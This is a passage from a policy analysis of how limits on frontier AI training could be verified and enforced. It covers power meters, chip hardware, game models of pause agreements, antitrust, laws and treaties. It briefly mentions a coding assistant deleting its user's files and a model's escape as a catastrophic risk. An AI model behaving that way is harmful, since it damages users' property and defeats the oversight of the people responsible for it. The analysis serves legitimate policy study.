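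*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whole sites, but with simulated data. A power meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Over a full day, it detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise tested, with false alarms in 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, that disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, so even an imperfect meter could slow a secret program. But at a daily false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 monitored sites would produce about one false alarm a day.

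Network taps would record the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but so far the device exists only as a schematic. Baker and colleagues warn that taps able to see all communication between chips would require new versions of some surrounding hardware.

The limits on connection speed between chips described earlier, which hinder training but still let the chips run models, would be simpler to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections only within groups of about 128 chips. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so the limits might have to become stricter over time.

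### Hardware that enforces the rules

Future chips could measure how much computation they perform. In one design, a small security processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed case, counts the chip's operations, and can block work that breaks the rules. If someone opens the case, the device disables itself. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a version for existing chips in one to two years and install it widely in another year. For features built into new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

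Ordinary chip security is not good enough for checking compliance. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired later, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Rivals would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on these devices, suggest that each side could supply one of two security processors, with the chip working only if both gave the same answer. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a factory slipped in n compromised devices and inspectors examined a share p of its output, their chance of finding at least one would be

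1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Checking one device in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 10 percent chance of detecting a batch of 100. Such sampling suits a compute cap, because a banned training run needs many chips. It protects much less well against model theft, for which one compromised device may be enough.

### People and intelligence agencies

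Secret projects need staff, who may disclose them. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose confidential channels, rewards, and regular meetings between employees and inspectors. These methods work for safety pledges as well as compute caps and could begin almost immediately. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI fired in October suggests that employees may want legal protection before they use these methods.

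Nobody knows how reliable these methods would be against a government that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. They will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a project.

National intelligence agencies can monitor another country's compliance without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing its sources, which makes it harder to persuade other countries that a breach occurred.

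### How long a rival has to respond

Detecting a breach is useful only while the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates this time using a model of a 36-month pause between two countries. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research, and one leads by six months. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would catch up with the paused leader after 12 months, which is the leader's response window. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

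The window shrinks even if both countries obey, and anyone who looked only at their models would not see it. The countries keep acquiring chips, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A breach that begins later therefore uses more compute and closes the same gap sooner. The follower would need only 8.6 months to close it if the breach began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

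Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter a breach at a price that both countries would accept. The answer depends on what each outcome is worth to them:

- C = 2.5 for each country if both pause.
- T = 3.2 for a country that breaks the pause and gets away with it.
- R = 1.0 for each country if both race.
- S = 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances.

To get these values, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. If neither country gains sole control, they split the 4 equally. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

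Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would discover a breach in progress, and w the response window in months. A breach escapes discovery throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). If the other country discovers it in time, it resumes development too, and both end up in a race. Obeying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ R + (T − R)e^(−mw).

Solving for m gives the minimum monitoring that deters a breach:

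m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

At the start of the pause, this is 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month, so such monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breach.

There is also a maximum, because neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. If one unit of monitoring costs η, they will accept at most

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the countries can have at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The minimum reaches this maximum when the window shrinks to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

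| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the model, racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. By month 24, the countries could still deter a breach, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

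### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

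If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a follower that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

If chip factories kept running at full speed during a pause, the pause would become harder to police every month because the amount of compute would keep growing. Limiting chip production could slow or stop this. MIRI's draft treaty allows such limits, and Gan's model suggests that they deserve more attention than they usually get. Better algorithms from permitted research could also shorten the time during which a pause can be policed, although Gan does not model this.

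Deterring a breach also takes much less monitoring than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. It obeys only because the 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating no better than cooperating. Even if the countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to on the first day, a breach would succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, and both countries would agree to this only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. A leader who underestimated the risk of being caught, or valued control more highly than Gan assumes, might well cheat.

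The dates are illustrative, since Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. When Gan replaces the probabilities of catastrophe with those from the racing model described earlier, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so a follower that knew this would not fear discovery.

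Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only getting there first mattered, the follower would gain little from cheating. The response window would matter as much as Gan supposes only if the follower could use a temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or military pressure.

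The game covers only one round of review, so the countries cannot build up trust, and a country that starts cheating cannot stop. More rounds could make cooperation easier to sustain. Every finding in the model is also true and public, while real sensors raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to a doubtful alarm in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. That would prevent an error from restarting a race, but if the steps took two months, the effect in Gan's model would be the same as a two-month delay in restarting, and the agreement would fail eight months earlier.

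### How often to check

A fixed annual review can come too late. At the start of Gan's pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to overtake the leader, which just matches a rule that inspectors must discover any breach within a year. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months. If it began cheating then and inspectors found out ten months afterward, they would have met their deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

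If inspections always detect a breach, the time between visits plus the time needed to respond must be shorter than the window. If restarting takes a month, inspectors could wait up to 11 months between visits at the start, 7.6 months after a year and 4.7 months after two. Real inspections can miss breaches, and if each had an even chance of detecting one, three visits within the window would raise the total chance to about 88 percent. By the end of the second year, this would require a visit roughly every seven weeks. An agreement could therefore shorten the time between inspections as the window shrinks, or end the pause before visits became too frequent to sustain.

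Sensors at declared sites work continuously, so they could easily meet this schedule. Hidden sites have no sensors, so finding them depends on informants or intelligence agencies, whose discoveries can't be scheduled. Gan's average of one finding every 31 months may be a reasonable estimate for hidden sites, though it looks far too slow for a monitored data center.

Companies may need even faster checks on one another. A rival three months behind would leave less time for checks than the follower Gan describes, especially if the rival relied mostly on its own research. A review that took as long as METR's review of Anthropic's February report would be a poor way to enforce a limit on pace.

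### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whose argument Gan summarizes, claim that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors at an AI data center might learn how to attack or sabotage it, or steal a model that cost billions of dollars to train. The leading country has more to lose from theft, so it may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply.

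Suppose that admitting inspectors reduces each country's security by a fixed amount, whatever the level of monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth 0.64 more than racing at the start of the pause, after monitoring costs. A security loss above 0.64 would therefore prevent any agreement. A loss of 0.5, a third of the gain from cooperation, would end the agreement before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

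During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, reconnaissance flights, seismographs and spies. This approach works less well for AI, because a satellite image of a data center does not show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers.

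Other arrangements can reduce what inspectors see. Inspectors could examine only randomly chosen racks, with the host's staff beside them, or check the cables between groups of chips without access to the code. Where no method gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues would have the operator switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This reveals almost nothing about the owner's models, but the owner loses the use of the chips. Some private sites already have a constant government presence. US slaughterhouses, for example, cannot operate without federal inspectors present. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and a data center's owner would find it much harder to accept inspectors from a rival power.

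Inspectors need more access to enforce a lower cap. Two governments enforcing a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could do much of the checking with satellites, chip counts and power meters, and could tolerate some error. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for nearly all the computing at every large site and search for many small ones. The lower cap leaves a wider margin of safety if it holds, but governments may be reluctant to allow the access it requires.

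## What makes developers and governments keep commitments

Detecting breaches deters them only if they have consequences. The other parties can threaten to resume racing, but doing so would also hurt those that kept their word. A developer that breaks a voluntary pledge may lose staff, customers or investors, or face a lawsuit. Domestic courts and regulators can also enforce a binding limit, and states can use trade measures to enforce one against each other.

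### What a broken pledge costs a developer

Reputation alone has been a weak restraint so far. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling superhuman AI, one of the few pledges to specify an amount of compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the team doing this work never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after its two leaders left, and the company received bad press but no penalty.

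Staff have more leverage, because developers compete for a small number of researchers. One of the two leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and soon joined Anthropic. Departures can also affect politics. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who wants a slowdown, lists a resignation and the Hugging Face attack among the events that did most to build support for action in Congress. But many employees own shares that will gain value if their company wins the race.

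Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. This argument is persuasive when the danger falls on the buyer, as with a coding assistant that deletes its user's files, but much less so when a model harms people other than the buyer or when a developer uses a dangerous model only for its own research.

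Investors may prefer speed. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* carried a headline reporting that shares of Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7 percent after the September call for a slowdown. These companies sell chips rather than frontier models, so the fall is better evidence of expected spending on hardware than of how investors judge a cautious developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public in 2026. US securities law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a reason to describe its safety practices accurately, though not to improve them.

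Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that US firms cut toxic emissions faster in states with more conservation group members, where stricter rules were a more credible threat. US AI companies face a similar threat. In an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast.

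Consumer protection law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to question executives under oath. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

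An FTC investigation into deception uses up a company's time and money even if it ends without a case. But the law punishes only false or misleading statements, so a developer can lower its exposure by promising less, or by calling its promises plans and recommendations. The FTC can therefore make pledges more honest but may also make them weaker.

### When voluntary commitments do better than imposed rules

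*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a regime in which developers choose whether to commit to safety and face punishment if they commit and then cheat. Two players race for a prize worth 10,000, which takes about 100 rounds of safe work to reach. Safe work costs 1 a round, while unsafe work costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but a player who wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Each round, the players also split a market income of 4 in proportion to their speed.

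With a 60 percent risk of disaster, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round.

| Own choice | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

The players face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, they are better off if both take the risk, and above it, safe work spreads without enforcement.

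Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who copy whichever strategies earn most. They compare two systems:

- Under imposed rules, anyone who works unsafely may face punishment.
- Under voluntary commitments, two players can agree to be safe, and only a player who breaks that agreement faces punishment. Players who never agreed may take risks freely.

The punishment slows the offender down. Either the wronged player imposes it, and loses some speed too, or an outside institution does.

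When the risk is low, effective punishment of all unsafe work makes players too cautious, while voluntary commitments leave them free to go faster. In the range where the two players' interests conflict, commitments also produce more safety than punishment alone if punishment is not very efficient. Players using the successful strategy commit, act safely with partners who also commit, punish those who break their commitments, and race against everyone else. At 60 percent risk, two such players earn about 51 each per round, while a player who refuses to commit ends up in a race and earns only 31.

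Commitments fail when punishing a cheat slows the punisher too much. In one case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. In another, the cheat slows by the same amount but the punisher stops completely, so cheats survive in the population. An institution that punishes cheats without joining the race avoids this problem, although weak penalties still work less well than strong ones.

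The model supports conditional pledges like Anthropic's only if someone can enforce them. It assumes that everyone notices a breach and that a commitment binds whoever makes it. Neither is true of most AI pledges. The model also has only two players, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players.

The case against imposed rules depends on counting only the racers' losses. If the public also lost as much as the prize was worth in a disaster, racing would be better for society only when the risk was below about 17 percent, instead of 33 percent. If the public lost ten times the value of the prize, the cutoff would be 3 percent. A rule that looks excessive to developers might therefore be justified for catastrophic risks.

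### The antitrust problem

Han and colleagues suggest that companies could use legal contracts to enforce their commitments. US competition law is an obstacle to a contract to slow AI development, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "per se rule" to agreements among competitors to restrict output, condemning them without examining their effects. They judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

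*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to four ways of organizing a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
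| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Existing law gives companies only partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks the act would cover joint safety tests and shared benchmarks, but probably not pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

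Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the act to allow temporary pauses tied to specific safety findings, or copy a 2015 law that exempts companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the FTC could also replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance, but guidance and review letters do not prevent private lawsuits.

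One such lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove an agreement, because companies may publicly favor the same policy without agreeing to do so.

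AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to pass one. Antitrust officials were skeptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new rivals. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward thought existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

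Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that earlier guidance on sharing cyber threats applies poorly to agreements on the pace of AI development, because threat reports are technical information, while companies compete on release dates and training investment. Most of the experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One observed that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

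David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, takes a more permissive view. He argues that preventing a catastrophe through an agreement increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions needed to make a legitimate collaboration work. No court has tested this argument on an AI slowdown.

An agreement on safety standards could be illegal if it kept companies from exceeding those standards. Clubic cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to clean them more than the law required. They were fined about $1 billion. AI developers would face less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum that each was free to exceed.

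A binding limit avoids the antitrust problem, since a company does not break the law by obeying a legal duty to stop. The part of Amodei's plan that limits pace is therefore much riskier as a private agreement than as a statute.

### Laws that turn pledges into duties

The European Union and California have already made some of the promises in frontier safety policies compulsory. The table compares their laws with a leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

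| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents, protect whistleblowers | Report incidents, accept independent audits, assess safety |
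| Strongest sanction | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of a model from the market | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Emergency order to suspend development or use |
| Status in late 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not passed |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. This resembles the Seoul promise, but the European Commission can now ask for evidence and fine a company that breaches its duties under the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has those duties and must show compliance in another way.

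SB 53 enforces pledges more directly, because a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law. It also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause.

Both laws use trigger thresholds, so neither caps training. The EU's power to withdraw a model comes closest to a limit, but it applies to the European market and might not stop a company from using the model elsewhere for research.

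The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike a compute limit, this power would not set a ceiling that developers know in advance.

Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. Court review protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a judge may struggle to decide in time whether an unfinished model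 meets this test.

### Penalties strong enough to enforce a cap

A fine deters a developer only if it exceeds what the developer expects to gain by breaking the rule. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum is far larger, but might still be too small. In Gan's racing model, a month's delay lowers a developer's odds of winning the prize, which costs it 2.5 percent of its expected profits. If those profits are worth ten times its annual revenue, the delay costs 25 percent of annual revenue, about eight times the EU's maximum fine. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the fine needed to deter them would double.

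Gan assumes the value of a month's lead, so the comparison shows only how easily a conventional fine could fall short. A cap would be more credible if the government could also stop the training run, confiscate the resulting model or cut off the developer's access to chips. These measures remove the gain from cheating without requiring the government to estimate it. They work only if the government acts before the developer has moved the model or used it to build another.

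Some proposals in Congress also target individuals. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Personal liability could deter executives who would treat a corporate fine as a business expense. It could also make engineers reluctant to report their own mistakes, unless the law protected those who came forward.

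### The Montreal Protocol: making membership pay

Governments can refuse to trade with each other, although they cannot fine each other. The clearest precedent for using trade this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It first required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and within a few years members had tightened this to a complete phase-out.

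The treaty took effect once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it met the same limits as members.

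Trade measures change the six-party example, in which a party that restrains itself gives up 1, everyone gains 0.3 from its restraint, and only four parties join. In the version with trade, the parties are countries, any two that trade with each other gain 0.3 each, and members trade only with members.

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
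| 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.3 | – |

A country that becomes the fourth member gets 1.1, less than the 1.5 it had outside, so the treaty could fail at the start. But the fifth and sixth countries to join both gain. If the treaty took effect only with five members, all six would have a reason to join and stay. The Montreal Protocol's ratification rule served this purpose by making sure outsiders would face a large bloc from the beginning.

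The threat of a trade ban also has to be credible, because a ban hurts the countries that impose it. With five members and one outsider, each member loses 0.3 in trade during the ban and gains 0.6 if the outsider gives in, half from renewed trade and half from the extra restraint.

Trade measures were only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. South Korea, which had its own CFC industry, joined in 1992, a decision often attributed to the trade rules. But developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies had also found substitutes that they could sell at a profit. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 percent. Because the trade measures, the money and the substitutes arrived at about the same time, it is hard to say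 how much each contributed.

An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips, as MIRI proposes, and also bar outsiders from selling AI services to members. These measures would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips, and a ban on services would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download. There is also no profitable substitute for being first to build the most capable AI, so an AI treaty would probably need larger rewards or penalties than the protocol did.

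### Export controls and sanctions

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. These controls may slow China's AI development, which would let a US-only cap on training compute last longer. But they give China no reason to accept a cap of its own, because the United States does not offer to lift them in return.

Amodei wants to keep the restrictions on chip sales to China while seeking an agreement with it. Wiblin likewise thinks stronger controls would improve the US negotiating position. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that China's state-run Global Times read Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Each view would be easier to test if Washington said which chip sales it would allow in return for which verified limits. China could accept the chips and later leave the agreement, so the sales would have to be gradual and the chips open to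 inspection.

Restricted chips also get past export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of both parties responded by pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill. Financial sanctions on companies that break the rules could help, but they would be hard to use against a major economy without provoking retaliation. In 2025, China retaliated against US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths.

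### Washington and Beijing

Neither government has accepted the case for slowing down. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and, after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He argues that the United States leads by at least a year and should not share that advantage. Measured lags of three to ten months for open-weight models suggest a shorter lead. A shorter lead makes a US-only slowdown riskier, but an agreement with China more valuable to Washington.

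Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an essay by Amodei. The essay asked for China's cooperation and for continued limits on China's chips, so the ministry's objection does not show how it would respond to a proposal with equal terms. The Chinese government takes some of the dangers of AI seriously. Its internet regulator has updated a safety framework that warns of losing control of AI, and its minister of state security has called for faster work on preventing AI risks. But senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown.

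The US and Chinese governments have agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). These steps don't limit training, but they could help a later agreement, because governments that suspect a breach need a way to ask for an explanation before they respond.

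### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. Crowell & Moring list a wide range of proposals, including a bill to require a way to shut down AI systems. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place.

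A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks a strong bill could overcome a filibuster but not a veto. A cap on training would presumably be harder to pass than rules on reporting, whistleblowers or security.

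Congress can also attach measures to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the defense budget, and require companies to testify. Wiblin would ask them what models they are training and with how much compute. Answers under oath would help a government set any future cap, since it has to know the size of current training runs first. He also expects that another serious incident could change what is politically possible within days, and urges supporters to draft laws in advance. Opponents could reasonably reply that laws passed in a panic tend to be badly designed, though that is also a reason to draft them early.

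### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Much of the content of the first laws came from voluntary pledges. Developers published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and California and the EU then required such documents. Lawmakers could see from the frameworks what companies considered practical. Companies that already had a framework also had less reason to oppose a rule that required the same of their rivals. Anthropic has now asked for legislation on several of its own practices.

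Critics fear that a pledge lets politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. This could happen if, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett theorize, companies restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth the effort. Trump can use the White House Accord to defend his view that AI companies should police themselves.

Federal law can also delay stricter rules if it replaces state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. A sponsor now proposes keeping stronger state laws in force. Companies argue that one national standard is cheaper to follow than many local ones. That is a fair point about paperwork, but a national standard that only copied today's pledges would prevent states from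 testing stricter rules.

The record so far supports both sides on different points. Pledges on transparency and testing have led to laws on the same subjects. No pledge has yet led to a legal limit on compute or pace, but lawmakers have had almost no pledges of that kind to copy. A joint pledge would be less likely to delay legislation if it had an expiry date and required companies to publish results before then. The accord has no expiry date, but its last deadline is 31 January 2027, four weeks after the new Congress takes office. Committees could then ask each company for its auditor's findings.
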